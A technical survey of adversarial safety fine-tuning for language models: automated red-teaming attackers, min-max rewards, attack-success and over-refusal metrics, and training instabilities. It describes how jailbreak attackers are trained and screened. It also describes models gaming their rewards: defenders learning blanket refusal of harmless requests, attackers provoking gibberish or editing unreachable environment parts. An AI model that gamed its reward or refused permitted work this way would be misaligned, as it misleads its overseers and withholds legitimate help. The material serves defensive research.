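# Silent failures of adversarial objectives in safety fine-tuning, and how to detect them

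## What adversarial safety training is and what counts as a silent failure

Fine-tuning is further training for a language model that has already learned to predict text. It uses a smaller set of examples or rewards to make the model behave in a particular way. Safety fine-tuning aims to make the model decline harmful requests and ignore malicious instructions planted in, say, a web page it reads. Some people will work hard to get past that training, so developers often build an adversary into it. The adversary searches for conditions under which the model misbehaves, the model trains on what the adversary finds, and the search starts again.

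Adversarial safety training is now done on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6.

Developers monitor such a run with a few metrics, mainly how often the attacks succeed. A silent failure happens when one of these metrics improves or holds steady while the property it is meant to measure does not. For example, the attack success rate can fall because the model has become safer or because the adversary has become weaker, and developers can't tell which from the rate alone.

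### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the desired one, averaged over the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, were working on image classifiers, and they put an adversary inside that average:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

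θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The adversary chooses a change δ from the allowed set S and adds it to the input. For images, S might contain every δ that changes each pixel by at most some small amount.

In the formula's inner problem, the weights stay fixed and the adversary looks for the allowed change that does the most damage, which is an attack on the current model. In the outer problem, training adjusts the weights so that even this worst change does little harm. In practice, training alternates between the two problems. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly nudged the pixels of their training images in the direction that raised the loss, then took an ordinary training step on the altered images. Any training goal in which a model minimises a loss that an adversary maximises is a min-max objective.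 Where the adversary produces inputs, the two players are usually called attacker and defender.

This objective is attractive because it offers a guarantee. If the inner maximum is small for an input, no allowed change to that input will fool the model, including changes nobody has thought of yet. But the guarantee covers only changes in the set S, and S is hard to specify for language. Small shifts in pixel values have no obvious counterpart in text, and an attacker can rewrite a sentence completely.

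A solution to the min-max problem is a saddle point, where changing only the model's weights cannot lower the loss and changing only the attack cannot raise it. Game theorists call this pair of weights and attack a Nash equilibrium.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that a language model defending against an attacker would answer every prompt safely if the two reached equilibrium. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers, and a reward model scores the answer between −1 and 1, with negative scores for unsafe answers and zero for a bare refusal. Because the score is a reward rather than a loss, the defender maximises it and the attacker minimises it. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt drew a negative score, the attacker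 could do better by switching to it, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

The argument depends on two things that training does not guarantee. The players must reach equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues concede is hard in practice, and the reward model must judge safety correctly, because its score defines what counts as "safe". A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem, because it scores zero on every prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore mix harmless requests into the game and penalise the defender for refusing them.

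### Four places for an adversary

The most familiar adversary in a safety pipeline is a set of attack prompts written by people or by another model. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the automated version, in which one language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. The model writing the questions had no special training as an attacker, and 3.7% of its half a million questions drew offensive replies, for a total of 18,444 failures. A developer can then train the chatbot to answer those questions properly.

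A second option is to leave the prompt unchanged and perturb the hidden activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. This is called latent adversarial training, and it perturbs activations much as Mądry and colleagues perturbed pixels. One reason to use it is to save compute. Text is discrete, so an attack on text must try many candidate wordings, which *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes takes a lot of compute inside a training loop. Activations are continuous, so the gradient methods that work on pixels also work on them.

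The adversary can also be a classifier trained to predict an attribute from the model's internal representations. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced this arrangement for a problem unrelated to safety, which was to train a classifier on labelled images from one collection so that it would also work on another. A second classifier predicted which collection an image came from, using the network's internal features. It received those features through a "gradient reversal layer", which passes them forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. Training therefore improves the second classifier's predictions while changing the features to make those predictions harder. The method is called domain-adversarial training, and a developer can apply it to any attribute that the representations should not reveal.

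Finally, in co-training, the adversary is a full model that learns in the same run as the defender, each against the other's current version. This approach builds on the generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). In that network, a generator produces fake samples while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. GPT-Red and the system of Liu and colleagues both use co-training; in the latter, a single model plays both adversary and defender. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that their game has the right solution, but the proof assumes that each player can be any function. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these networks points out that the convergence results do not apply to deep networks, because training updates their weights rather than the functions directly.

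### The numbers that people watch

Evaluations usually report the attack success rate as their main result. Some define it as the share of attacks that work, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many others count the share of harmful goals that the attacker reached, with any number of tries per goal. The second figure rises with the number of tries, so an attack success rate means very little unless the number of attempts is reported with it. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful prompts, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to a small Llama 2 chat model at a setting that makes its answers more random, and reached a success rate of 83%.

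The judge decides whether an attack succeeded. It can be a person, a program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot", or another language model. In training, the judge's verdict usually also sets the reward, so its mistakes affect what the model learns. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, under the conditions of real attack testing, the judges did on average only slightly better than chance. The human annotators saw only answers that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the study is better evidence about false alarms than about harm that judges miss. Missed harm is the more dangerous error for a safety team because it makes a weak model look robust.

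The opposite problem is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process. Every min-max objective for safety needs a measure of over-refusal as well as attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. One measure cannot substitute for the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models, whose over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%.

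### Why the reported number is only a lower bound

The min-max formula contains a true maximum, but nobody computes it. A real adversary runs a limited method for a limited time and returns the worst case it finds. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that one can never be certain an attack has found the true worst case. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) discusses what this implies for evaluation.

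Take any actual adversary. For each input it picks one change from the allowed set S. The loss at that change cannot be larger than the largest loss in S. This is true for every input, so it stays true of the average:

found loss ≤ worst-case loss

The same thing written as an equation is more useful:

found loss = worst-case loss − gap

The gap between the worst-case loss and the loss the adversary finds is never negative. Uesato and colleagues call this gap the model's "obscurity" to that adversary, and it measures the failures the adversary misses. The found loss can therefore drop because the worst case improves or because the gap widens. A training run shows only the found loss, so it doesn't show which of the two happened.

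A measured attack success rate is likewise a lower bound on the true rate, leaving aside chance variation in the sample of goals, because another attacker may reach harmful goals that this one missed. This assumes a sound judge, since one that counts harmless answers as successes can push the measured rate above the true one.

Suppose a team trains a defender for a week, and the attack it relies on succeeds 2% of the time both before and after. An outside group then tries a stronger attack on the finished model and succeeds 60% of the time. The training helped a good deal if the stronger attack would have succeeded 90% of the time beforehand, but did harm if it would have succeeded only 20% of the time. The team's own chart would be a flat line at 2% in either case.

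The gap between measured and true robustness can be very large. Uesato and colleagues attacked published defences for image classifiers with a search method that does not rely on gradients. One defence fell from 75% accuracy under its original test to below 10%, and another fell from 75% to zero. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had scored 47%, and Uesato and colleagues could show only that its true accuracy was lower than that. This suggests that a min-max objective with a strong inner attack can produce real robustness, but the evidence is only as good as the attacks tried, since a stronger one might reduce accuracy further.

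### Three forms of silent failure

The gap can widen because the adversary deteriorates. The game then collapses, meaning that both players keep training but the attacks no longer cover the failures that matter. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned of a generator that produces nearly the same output whatever its input, which they called "the Helvetica scenario" and which is now called mode collapse. Attackers built from language models also do this. When Perez and colleagues trained their question-writer by reinforcement learning, its questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A defender trained against this attacker could greatly reduce the success rate by learning to handle one question. Wallace and colleagues saw the same narrowing in early runs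 with a single defender. Detecting it requires reading the attacks, or at least comparing them with one another, because the success rate doesn't reveal it. The game can also break down in a different way if the players cycle through the same strategies without either improving.

A defender overfits to the adversary when it learns to resist that attacker's habits and little else. The attacker may be as strong as ever, but the defender's failures have moved to places where the attacker does not search. Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red partly because collections of attacks from people or production traffic are limited in size, and models quickly overfit to their patterns while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. The defense a model learns can be very shallow. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* observes that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe under ordinary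 evaluation, although its training may never have taught it to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. Overfitting shows up only when the model is tested against a held-out attacker, meaning one not used in training.

False assurance from the test arises when the evaluation after training could not have detected a failure. The test attacker may be too weak or too similar to the training attacker, or the judge may miss harmful answers. This can happen even when the adversarial training itself worked properly, and it can also hide the other two failures. It is common in published work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

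## Choosing what the attacker and the defender are rewarded for

Before training an attacker and a defender against each other, a developer must decide which outcomes to reward for each. Reinforcement learning then strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, whether or not the developer intended it. A defender can score well by refusing every request, and an attacker can do so by provoking nonsense or by pursuing an easier goal than the one it was given. The reward curves look good in all these cases, so the developer has to find the shortcuts by working out what reward different behaviours would earn and by measuring what the reward leaves out.

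### When refusing everything pays

Suppose a defender either answers or refuses each prompt. It earns +1 for a right decision, meaning that it answers a benign prompt or refuses a harmful one, and −1 for a wrong decision. Let b be the share of benign prompts. A defender that refuses everything is right on all the harmful prompts and wrong on all the benign ones, so its average reward is

(1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b

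Now take a defender that tries to tell the two kinds apart and gets a share e of its decisions wrong. It earns

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

Refusing every prompt therefore earns more than discriminating whenever the benign fraction b is smaller than the discriminating defender's error rate e. If 10% of the prompts are benign and the discriminating defender errs on 20%, refusing everything earns 0.8 and discriminating earns 0.6. Training will push the model towards refusing everything, and the attack success rate will fall to zero.

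A stronger attacker makes this worse, because disguising harmful prompts as benign ones raises e. The obvious remedy is to raise b. When half the prompts are benign, refusing everything earns zero reward, and any defender that does better than chance earns more.

The inequality also holds inside any group of prompts that the defender can recognise. If nearly all the elaborate role-play prompts in training are harmful, the defender can increase its reward by refusing every role-play prompt, even when half of all prompts are benign. The model then answers plain requests normally but refuses harmless ones that are built like a jailbreak. Several published systems show this pattern.

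In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study a game in which the attacker spreads a harmful goal over several turns of conversation. The defender loses a point only if the conversation as a whole turns out harmful, and benign conversations don't count. The paper proves that refusing everything is an equilibrium, provided that refusals alone cannot complete a harmful conversation, because a defender that always refuses never loses a point and no strategy can do better. A team could therefore run this game to perfect convergence and get a useless model. La Malfa and colleagues propose instead choosing, among the defenders that never fail, the one that is most helpful in the worst benign case.

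In practice, developers include helpfulness in the reward. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives the defender one minus the attack's score on adversarial goals and a helpfulness score on benign ones. GPT-Red has a neater solution, because its defenders are agents that have tasks to complete. Wallace and colleagues plant the attack partway through a task, for instance in a search result, and reward the defender for resisting the attack and completing the task, so a defender that simply stops does not earn the full reward.

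### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the system of Liu and colleagues, includes the benign prompts in the game. Each round starts from a seed prompt taken from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and benign requests. Half of the 26,000 seeds are benign, and half of each kind go to the defender unchanged. The model, acting as attacker, rewrites the rest, either disguising a harmful request or making a benign one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The same model then answers as defender. It reasons privately in both roles before it writes.

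A classifier then labels three things: whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender's reward has one part for harm and one for refusal, and the attacker receives the same total with the sign flipped. Liu and colleagues leave the size of each part adjustable. With both set to 1, the defender earns the following:

| Prompt | Defender's answer | Harm part | Refusal part | Total |
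|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer, no refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer, no refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Benign | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

These rewards are more favorable to blanket refusal than the simple ±1 scheme, because the defender still receives the harm part of the reward when it refuses a benign prompt. If half the prompts are benign, refusing everything gives an average reward of 1. A defender that tries to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, with error rate e on both, averages 2 − 3e, which is less than 1 when e exceeds one third. Under the ±1 scheme, blanket refusal does better only when e exceeds one half. A balanced set of seeds therefore protects against over-refusal only while the defender is reasonably accurate.

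The safety theorem covers a simpler game than the one Self-RedTeam trains on. The training reward also includes a bonus for following the required format and, for the attacker only, a bonus for keeping the seed's intent. Neither bonus is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as soft versions of rules that each player must obey. On that reading, the theorem applies exactly only if the penalty for breaking a rule is infinite, and approximately if the penalty is large enough.

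Training may also never reach the equilibrium that the theorem assumes. *DACE* (2026), which builds on a related game, notes that training large models drifts into local optima where the attacker repeats a few attacks and the defender loses its resistance to earlier ones.

Self-RedTeam made models safer. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on held-out jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. The attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86.4% to 48.9%, and the model still answered 97.9% of benign prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, down from 99.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, and compliance with the benign prompts fell from 98.4% to 93.6%. Self-play also reduced attack success more than training on a fixed set of attacks did. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate was 37.2% after self-play and 50.5% after training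 on fixed attacks, though benign compliance was about two points lower with self-play.

The five finished models gave harmful answers to between 21% and 54% of the WildJailbreak attacks, even though the training curves showed the judge rating close to 100% of the defender's answers harmless late in training. Liu and colleagues take this high rating as a sign that the run had approached the safe region their theorem predicts. But training had produced a defender that its own attacker could rarely beat, which is a much weaker result than resisting every attacker.

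The game's reward also measures little about the quality of a benign answer beyond whether it is a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore mix in ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's good answers. Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instruction following, dropped from 36.9% to 21.0% without this fine-tuning and was 38.1% with it. The reward alone doesn't explain the drop, since a run without private reasoning kept a rate of 37.7% with no extra fine-tuning.

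### AdvGame: rewards that are not opposites

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a zero-sum reward is the wrong choice for safety. Their system, AdvGame, trains the defender to comply with benign requests and to deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information instead of a flat refusal. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker would score well by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. This is easier than defeating the defender's safety training, so the attacker would focus on it and the defender would learn little about real jailbreaks.

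AdvGame instead swaps the two goals. On a harmful seed, the defender earns reward for deflecting and the attacker does when the defender complies. On a benign seed, the defender earns reward for complying and the attacker does when the defender deflects. Gibberish now scores badly for both players. The attacker can win only by making the defender mistake a harmful request for a benign one, or the reverse.

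*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also trains a single model in both roles, however, defends zero-sum rewards on the grounds that they stabilise training and rule out degenerate solutions in which both players' scores rise together. Whether a zero-sum reward gives the attacker the right goal depends on whether a low defender score always means a safety failure. If unreadable answers also score low, the attacker can earn reward by getting the defender to produce them. AdvGame's judge is instructed to put unreadable answers in the lowest band. Self-RedTeam's classifiers would probably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, which would earn the defender full marks on a benign prompt. The risk in that case is that the defender, rather than the attacker, learns to exploit the reward.

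AdvGame also checks that each rewritten prompt keeps the intent of its seed. An attack that fails this check cannot win a comparison against one that passes, and the defender learns nothing from it.

Finally, AdvGame gives the attacker and defender separate weights. Paulus and colleagues reason that a model that writes harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. Sharing weights can also lead to an attacker that refuses to attack, which would make any defender look safer than it is. This can happen even with separate weights. The standard Llama-3.1-8B refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a version with its refusals removed.

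Sharing one model between attacker and defender can also cancel the training signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers training that scores one output in both roles of a zero-sum game and normalises all the scores together. Each reward r is then matched by −r for the same output, so the updates cancel exactly and the model learns nothing from the game. Self-RedTeam avoids this by normalising each role's rewards separately, a step that Liu and colleagues found critical. Sharing costs less because only one model needs training and hosting.

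### What AdvGame gained and lost

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with the original models and with Self-RedTeam. In the table below, MMLU tests general knowledge and Arena-Hard tests open-ended answers. HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN are sets of jailbreak prompts. WildJailbreak also has a benign part, which contains harmless prompts built like jailbreaks. XSTest's benign prompts are plain questions with alarming words. All figures are percentages.

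| Model and training | MMLU ↑ | Arena-Hard ↑ | HarmBench attacks ↓ | WildJailbreak attacks ↓ | DAN attacks ↓ | WildJailbreak benign compliance ↑ | XSTest benign compliance ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 71.8 | 55.5 | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 71.9 | 52.2 | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 71.8 | 61.3 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
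| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 69.3 | 33.6 | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 64.8 | 13.6 | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 69.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 88.0 |

The original Qwen2.5-7B scores 69.6% on WildJailbreak attacks here and 86.4% in Liu and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different judges, so scores are only meaningfully comparable within one paper.

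The result on Qwen is strong. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 69.6% to 8.5%, general knowledge held steady, open-ended answers improved, and compliance with benign prompts fell by less than six points. The attack figures on Llama look about as good, apart from DAN, but compliance with benign WildJailbreak prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, meaning the trained model refused or deflected almost a third of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. This drop did not show up on XSTest, where compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

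Paulus and colleagues blame a weak attacker. They argue that the Llama attacker produced too few benign prompts that were hard to recognise as benign, so the defender never learned to answer them. That fits the inequality between b and e: if few of the jailbreak-like prompts in training are benign, refusing all of them earns more reward. They point to a similar gap in their Self-RedTeam runs, with 72.8% compliance on Llama against 98.4% on Qwen. But they retrained the Llama version themselves, and Liu and colleagues report 93.6% compliance for their own Llama version. Llama's limits as an attacker can't be the full explanation if another run with the same base model largely avoided the problem. Paulus and colleagues also mention that adding varied benign prompts with a jailbreak's structure to the training data would be a simple remedy, which they left out to keep the experiment clean.

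It is hard to say how much of AdvGame's gain comes from the swapped rewards. The nearest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that also learns from a numerical score for each answer, and this version differs mainly in its payoffs and its separate weights. On Qwen, it cut WildJailbreak attack success to 22.3%, against 41.1% for Self-RedTeam, so the two changes together seem to help. On Llama, it cut attack success to 1.5%, the lowest of any method compared, but it complied with only 45.6% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, so swapping the rewards did not prevent over-refusal.

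To isolate the trained attacker's contribution, Paulus and colleagues repeated the Qwen run with a fixed attacker, which had learned to write prompts in the right format but not to make them succeed. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% with a trained attacker. On DAN it was 15.0% compared with 10.3%, and on HarmBench 5.1% compared with 4.7%. Training the attacker therefore roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak. But the original model had started at 69.6% on that benchmark, so the fixed attacker was enough for 53 of the 61 points of improvement. Two other design choices, averaging the models' weights over time and having the judge compare answers in pairs, made a larger difference than training the attacker.

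### MAGIC: the defender moves second

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) keep the zero-sum core in *MAGIC* but use separate models for the attacker and the defender, and treat the game as sequential. The defender sees the attacker's prompt before answering, so *MAGIC* requires a best response to every possible prompt. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium closes a gap in the ordinary Nash equilibrium, where the defender must respond as well as possible only to the prompts that the attacker actually sends. On any other prompt, the defender's average score only has to be high enough that the attacker has no reason to switch to it. A model that samples its answers could meet that condition and still occasionally give an unsafe answer. At a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every answer the defender might give is safe, as long as a safe fallback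 exists for each prompt. The limits of Liu and colleagues' theorem apply here too. Wen and colleagues approximate the equilibrium by freezing one player while they train the other, then swapping.

In the MAGIC paper's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC cut WildJailbreak attack success from 70.1% to 19.8%, while Self-RedTeam cut it to 44.2%. Benign compliance fell only from 99.2% to 96.8%. Among the five trained versions the paper compared to find out which parts of the system mattered, the full system had the highest WildJailbreak attack success rate. The rate was 12.7% with the attacker frozen and 8.0% with an untrained base model as attacker. A team choosing by attack success alone would therefore have rejected the full system, even though it complied with 94.5% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 81.2% for the version with the frozen attacker and 88.8% for the one with the untrained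 attacker. In this experiment, co-training made the defender more discriminating but not harder to attack.

### What to measure besides attack success

Measuring over-refusal takes at least two tests, one with plain harmless questions and one with harmless prompts built like jailbreaks. Wen and colleagues also trained a defender on plain harmful prompts without an attacker. It complied with 99.6% of the benign prompts in XSTest but only 49.6% of those in WildJailbreak. Liu and colleagues found the same gap between the two tests when they trained Llama-3.1-8B without private reasoning. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell to 2.4% and XSTest compliance rose from 92.4% to 98.5%, but compliance on WildJailbreak's benign prompts fell from 98.4% to 52.8%. A team that measured only the first two would have concluded that the training had worked.

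Evaluations should report the change in refusals alongside the change in attack success, as La Malfa and colleagues do for their multi-turn defenders. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate against their Gemma model fell by 5.9 percentage points, while its refusal rate on benign prompts rose by 10.5 points. Some of that safety gain may therefore come from the model being more cautious in general. The trade-off was better for their Qwen model, with attack success down 8.1 points and benign refusals up 5.3.

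Developers should also track the share of incoherent replies separately, because a judge that scores only harm will rate gibberish as safe. They can use a separate classifier to rate whether each answer is readable and addresses the request, and should read a random sample of answers to both harmful and benign prompts. A rising share on harmful prompts suggests that the attacker has found a way to make the defender incoherent. If the share rises on benign prompts too, the defender itself is deteriorating. The attacker can also fail by itself, for instance by drifting from its goal. La Malfa and colleagues' judge has a separate verdict for botched attacks, so that they don't count as successful defences.

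The last figure to log is the share of attacks that keep the seed's intent. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, its success rate stayed high, but the share of faithful rewrites fell to about 60%. Such an attacker could turn a benign seed into an openly harmful request and be rewarded when the defender answers. This drift also changes the mix of prompts. If half the seeds are benign and rewriting makes 40% of those harmful, the benign share of prompts falls from 50% to 30%, which makes blanket refusal more rewarding for the defender.

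Refusal rewards can also misfire when a rewrite turns a harmful seed into a harmless prompt. Self-RedTeam bases this reward on the rewritten prompt, so it treats the rewrite as benign. MAGIC's formula refers to the original seed, and its attacker gets no bonus for preserving the seed's intent. If a rewrite loses the harmful intent, MAGIC penalizes the defender for answering a harmless question.

For agents, the equivalent check is whether a real adversary could have carried out the attack. The easiest attack in training may be to edit parts of the defender's environment that no outsider could reach. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red alter only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files. They screen its attacks with programs and language models, and give invalid attacks zero reward. The share of attacks that the screen rejects is worth plotting next to the success rate, since a rise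 means that the attacker is shifting toward cheating.

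## Keeping the two players from cycling or stalling

Even with sensible rewards, a co-training run can stop making progress. One player may get so far ahead that the other has nothing to learn from, or both may keep changing without either improving. Researchers found both problems in generative adversarial networks long before anyone co-trained language models for safety, and they worked out why the problems don't show up in the loss curves.

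### When one player wins too easily

The generator in such a network learns from the discriminator's slope, meaning how much the discriminator's score would change if a fake sample changed slightly. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that this slope vanishes as the discriminator improves. Real images and generated images each fill only a thin sliver of the space of possible pixel arrangements, and two such slivers almost never line up. A perfect discriminator therefore exists, and it is flat around nearly every sample, so it gives the generator no direction to move in. If the actual discriminator is within ε of the perfect one, the generator's gradient is smaller than

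M × ε / (1 − ε)

where M limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights.

Arjovsky and Bottou trained networks for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, then froze each generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps. In one case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 steps. A common fix is to give the generator a loss whose gradient doesn't vanish. But in the same experiments, that gradient grew quickly and became noisy, and the resulting updates made the samples worse. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest adding noise to the discriminator's inputs instead, which blurs the real and fake data until they overlap.

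An attacker that writes text can't follow the defender's gradient, but it can stall in a similar way. Many co-training systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several outputs for the same prompt and the update favours those that score above the group's average. If every output earns the same reward, none is above average. *Learning to Attack and Defend* sets the update to zero for such groups.

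Suppose the attacker makes eight attempts per goal, and each attempt either works or fails. The attacker can learn from a group of eight only if it contains both successes and failures. If attempts work 20% of the time, 83% of groups meet that condition. If they work 1% of the time, only 8% do. The attacker therefore learns little when new attacks are most needed. Meanwhile, the attack success rate is low and steady, which is what the team hoped to see.

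*Learning to Attack and Defend* reduces the problem by scoring both the attacker's prompt and the defender's answer, with answers scored on a scale from 0 to 1. It also trains the attacker alone before co-training so that the defender doesn't dominate early on. A team can watch for stalling by plotting the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal. The team should calculate this share from the attack score alone, because an attacker can keep earning varied rewards for well-written prompts long after it has stopped breaking the defender.

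### A game that circles forever

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) introduces the Dirac-GAN, which reduces the adversarial game to two numbers, θ and ψ. The real data sit at zero, the generator places all its fake data at θ, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ. In the simplest version, the payoff is θψ, which the generator tries to lower and the discriminator tries to raise. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0.

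For a safety version, let θ be positive when the defender guards mainly against role-play attacks and negative when it guards mainly against attacks written in code. Let ψ be positive when the attacker prefers code and negative when it prefers role-play. The attacker does well when θψ is positive, because the defender is then guarding mainly against the wrong type of attack.

Suppose both players update at the same time with step size η:

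new θ = θ − ηψ

new ψ = ψ + ηθ

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

(new θ)² + (new ψ)² = (1 + η²)(θ² + ψ²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by only about half a percent per step, but after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far from equilibrium as when they started. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. This failure is easy to spot because the payoff swings more and more widely.

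Now suppose the players take turns, so that the second responds to the first one's new position:

new θ = θ − ηψ

new ψ = ψ + η × (new θ)

In this case the quantity θ² + ψ² − ηθψ stays constant. For small η it describes a closed, almost circular curve that the players go round forever. If they start at θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with η = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps. The payoff swings between roughly −0.48 and 0.53, but its average over a lap is 0.025, very close to the equilibrium value of zero. A chart that smooths the loss over a few hundred steps would show a flat line near zero, so the run would look converged. Several language-model systems update the players in turn like this, including those from Wen and colleagues and from *Learning to Attack and Defend*.

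### What the usual remedies assume

A gradient penalty reduces the discriminator's payoff as its slope gets steeper. In the θψ game, it subtracts (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets the strength of the penalty. With simultaneous updates and γ below 2, the orbit changes in size by an average factor of √(1 − ηγ + η²) per step, so it shrinks as long as γ is larger than η. With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, it shrinks by about 4.6% per step.

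Mescheder and colleagues prove that such penalties also work for larger networks if training starts close to an equilibrium and uses small enough learning rates. The generator must also be able to reproduce the real data exactly, and the discriminator must be able to detect any departure from them. A safety team can't check whether training starts close enough, since it doesn't know where the equilibrium is. Noise on the inputs can also stabilise the Dirac-GAN, but only if the payoff curves in the right way. With the straight payoff θψ, noise does nothing to stop the cycling.

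Another remedy is to give the players different learning rates. If one player learns fast enough to stay near its best response, the slower player faces something close to an ordinary minimisation problem. This assumes that the best response changes smoothly. In the θψ game it jumps from one extreme to the other as θ crosses zero, and Mescheder and colleagues found that different rates did not help. With step sizes a and b, simultaneous updates make the iterates grow by a factor of √(1 + ab) per step, so changing the ratio between the rates changes the shape of the orbit but does not remove the instability. A language-model attacker could easily face the same kind of jump if its best attack switches from role-play to code as soon as the defender's weak spot moves.

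Weight averaging looks more promising, because the average position over a full lap is exactly the equilibrium. But the averaging window has to be much longer than a lap. An exponential average that keeps 95% of its old value at each step covers about 20 steps, so it would shrink the 63-step orbit by only a little over half. Averaging also relies on the payoff being linear in each player's position. Neural networks aren't linear in their weights, so a network with averaged weights may not behave like the average of the original networks.

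Averaging the weights at the end doesn't affect training. If a team instead trains each player against the other's average, the θψ game gets worse, because each player reacts to where its opponent used to be and the orbit spirals outwards.

### What changes when the players write text

The lessons from generative adversarial networks apply most directly to latent adversarial training and domain-adversarial training, where gradients flow between the two players. When the attacker writes text, no gradient flows from the defender's answer back through the attacker's words, so a gradient penalty has no direct counterpart. Co-trained language models learn instead from rewards on sampled text, which adds a lot of noise.

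The defender also has the advantage of seeing the attack before it responds, which neither player can do in the θψ game. Paulus and colleagues analyse an idealised "tabular" defender, which can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. This defender can learn the right answer to each prompt and keep it. Its best policy therefore doesn't depend on the attacker, and on this analysis it has no reason to cycle.

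Real defenders fall short of this ideal in two ways. They use the same weights for every prompt, so training on new attacks can undo what they learned from earlier ones. They also can't observe the intent behind a prompt, so their best response shifts with the mix of harmful and benign prompts that the attacker sends. Cycling in language models is therefore likely to show up as forgetting, or as swings between refusing too much and too little.

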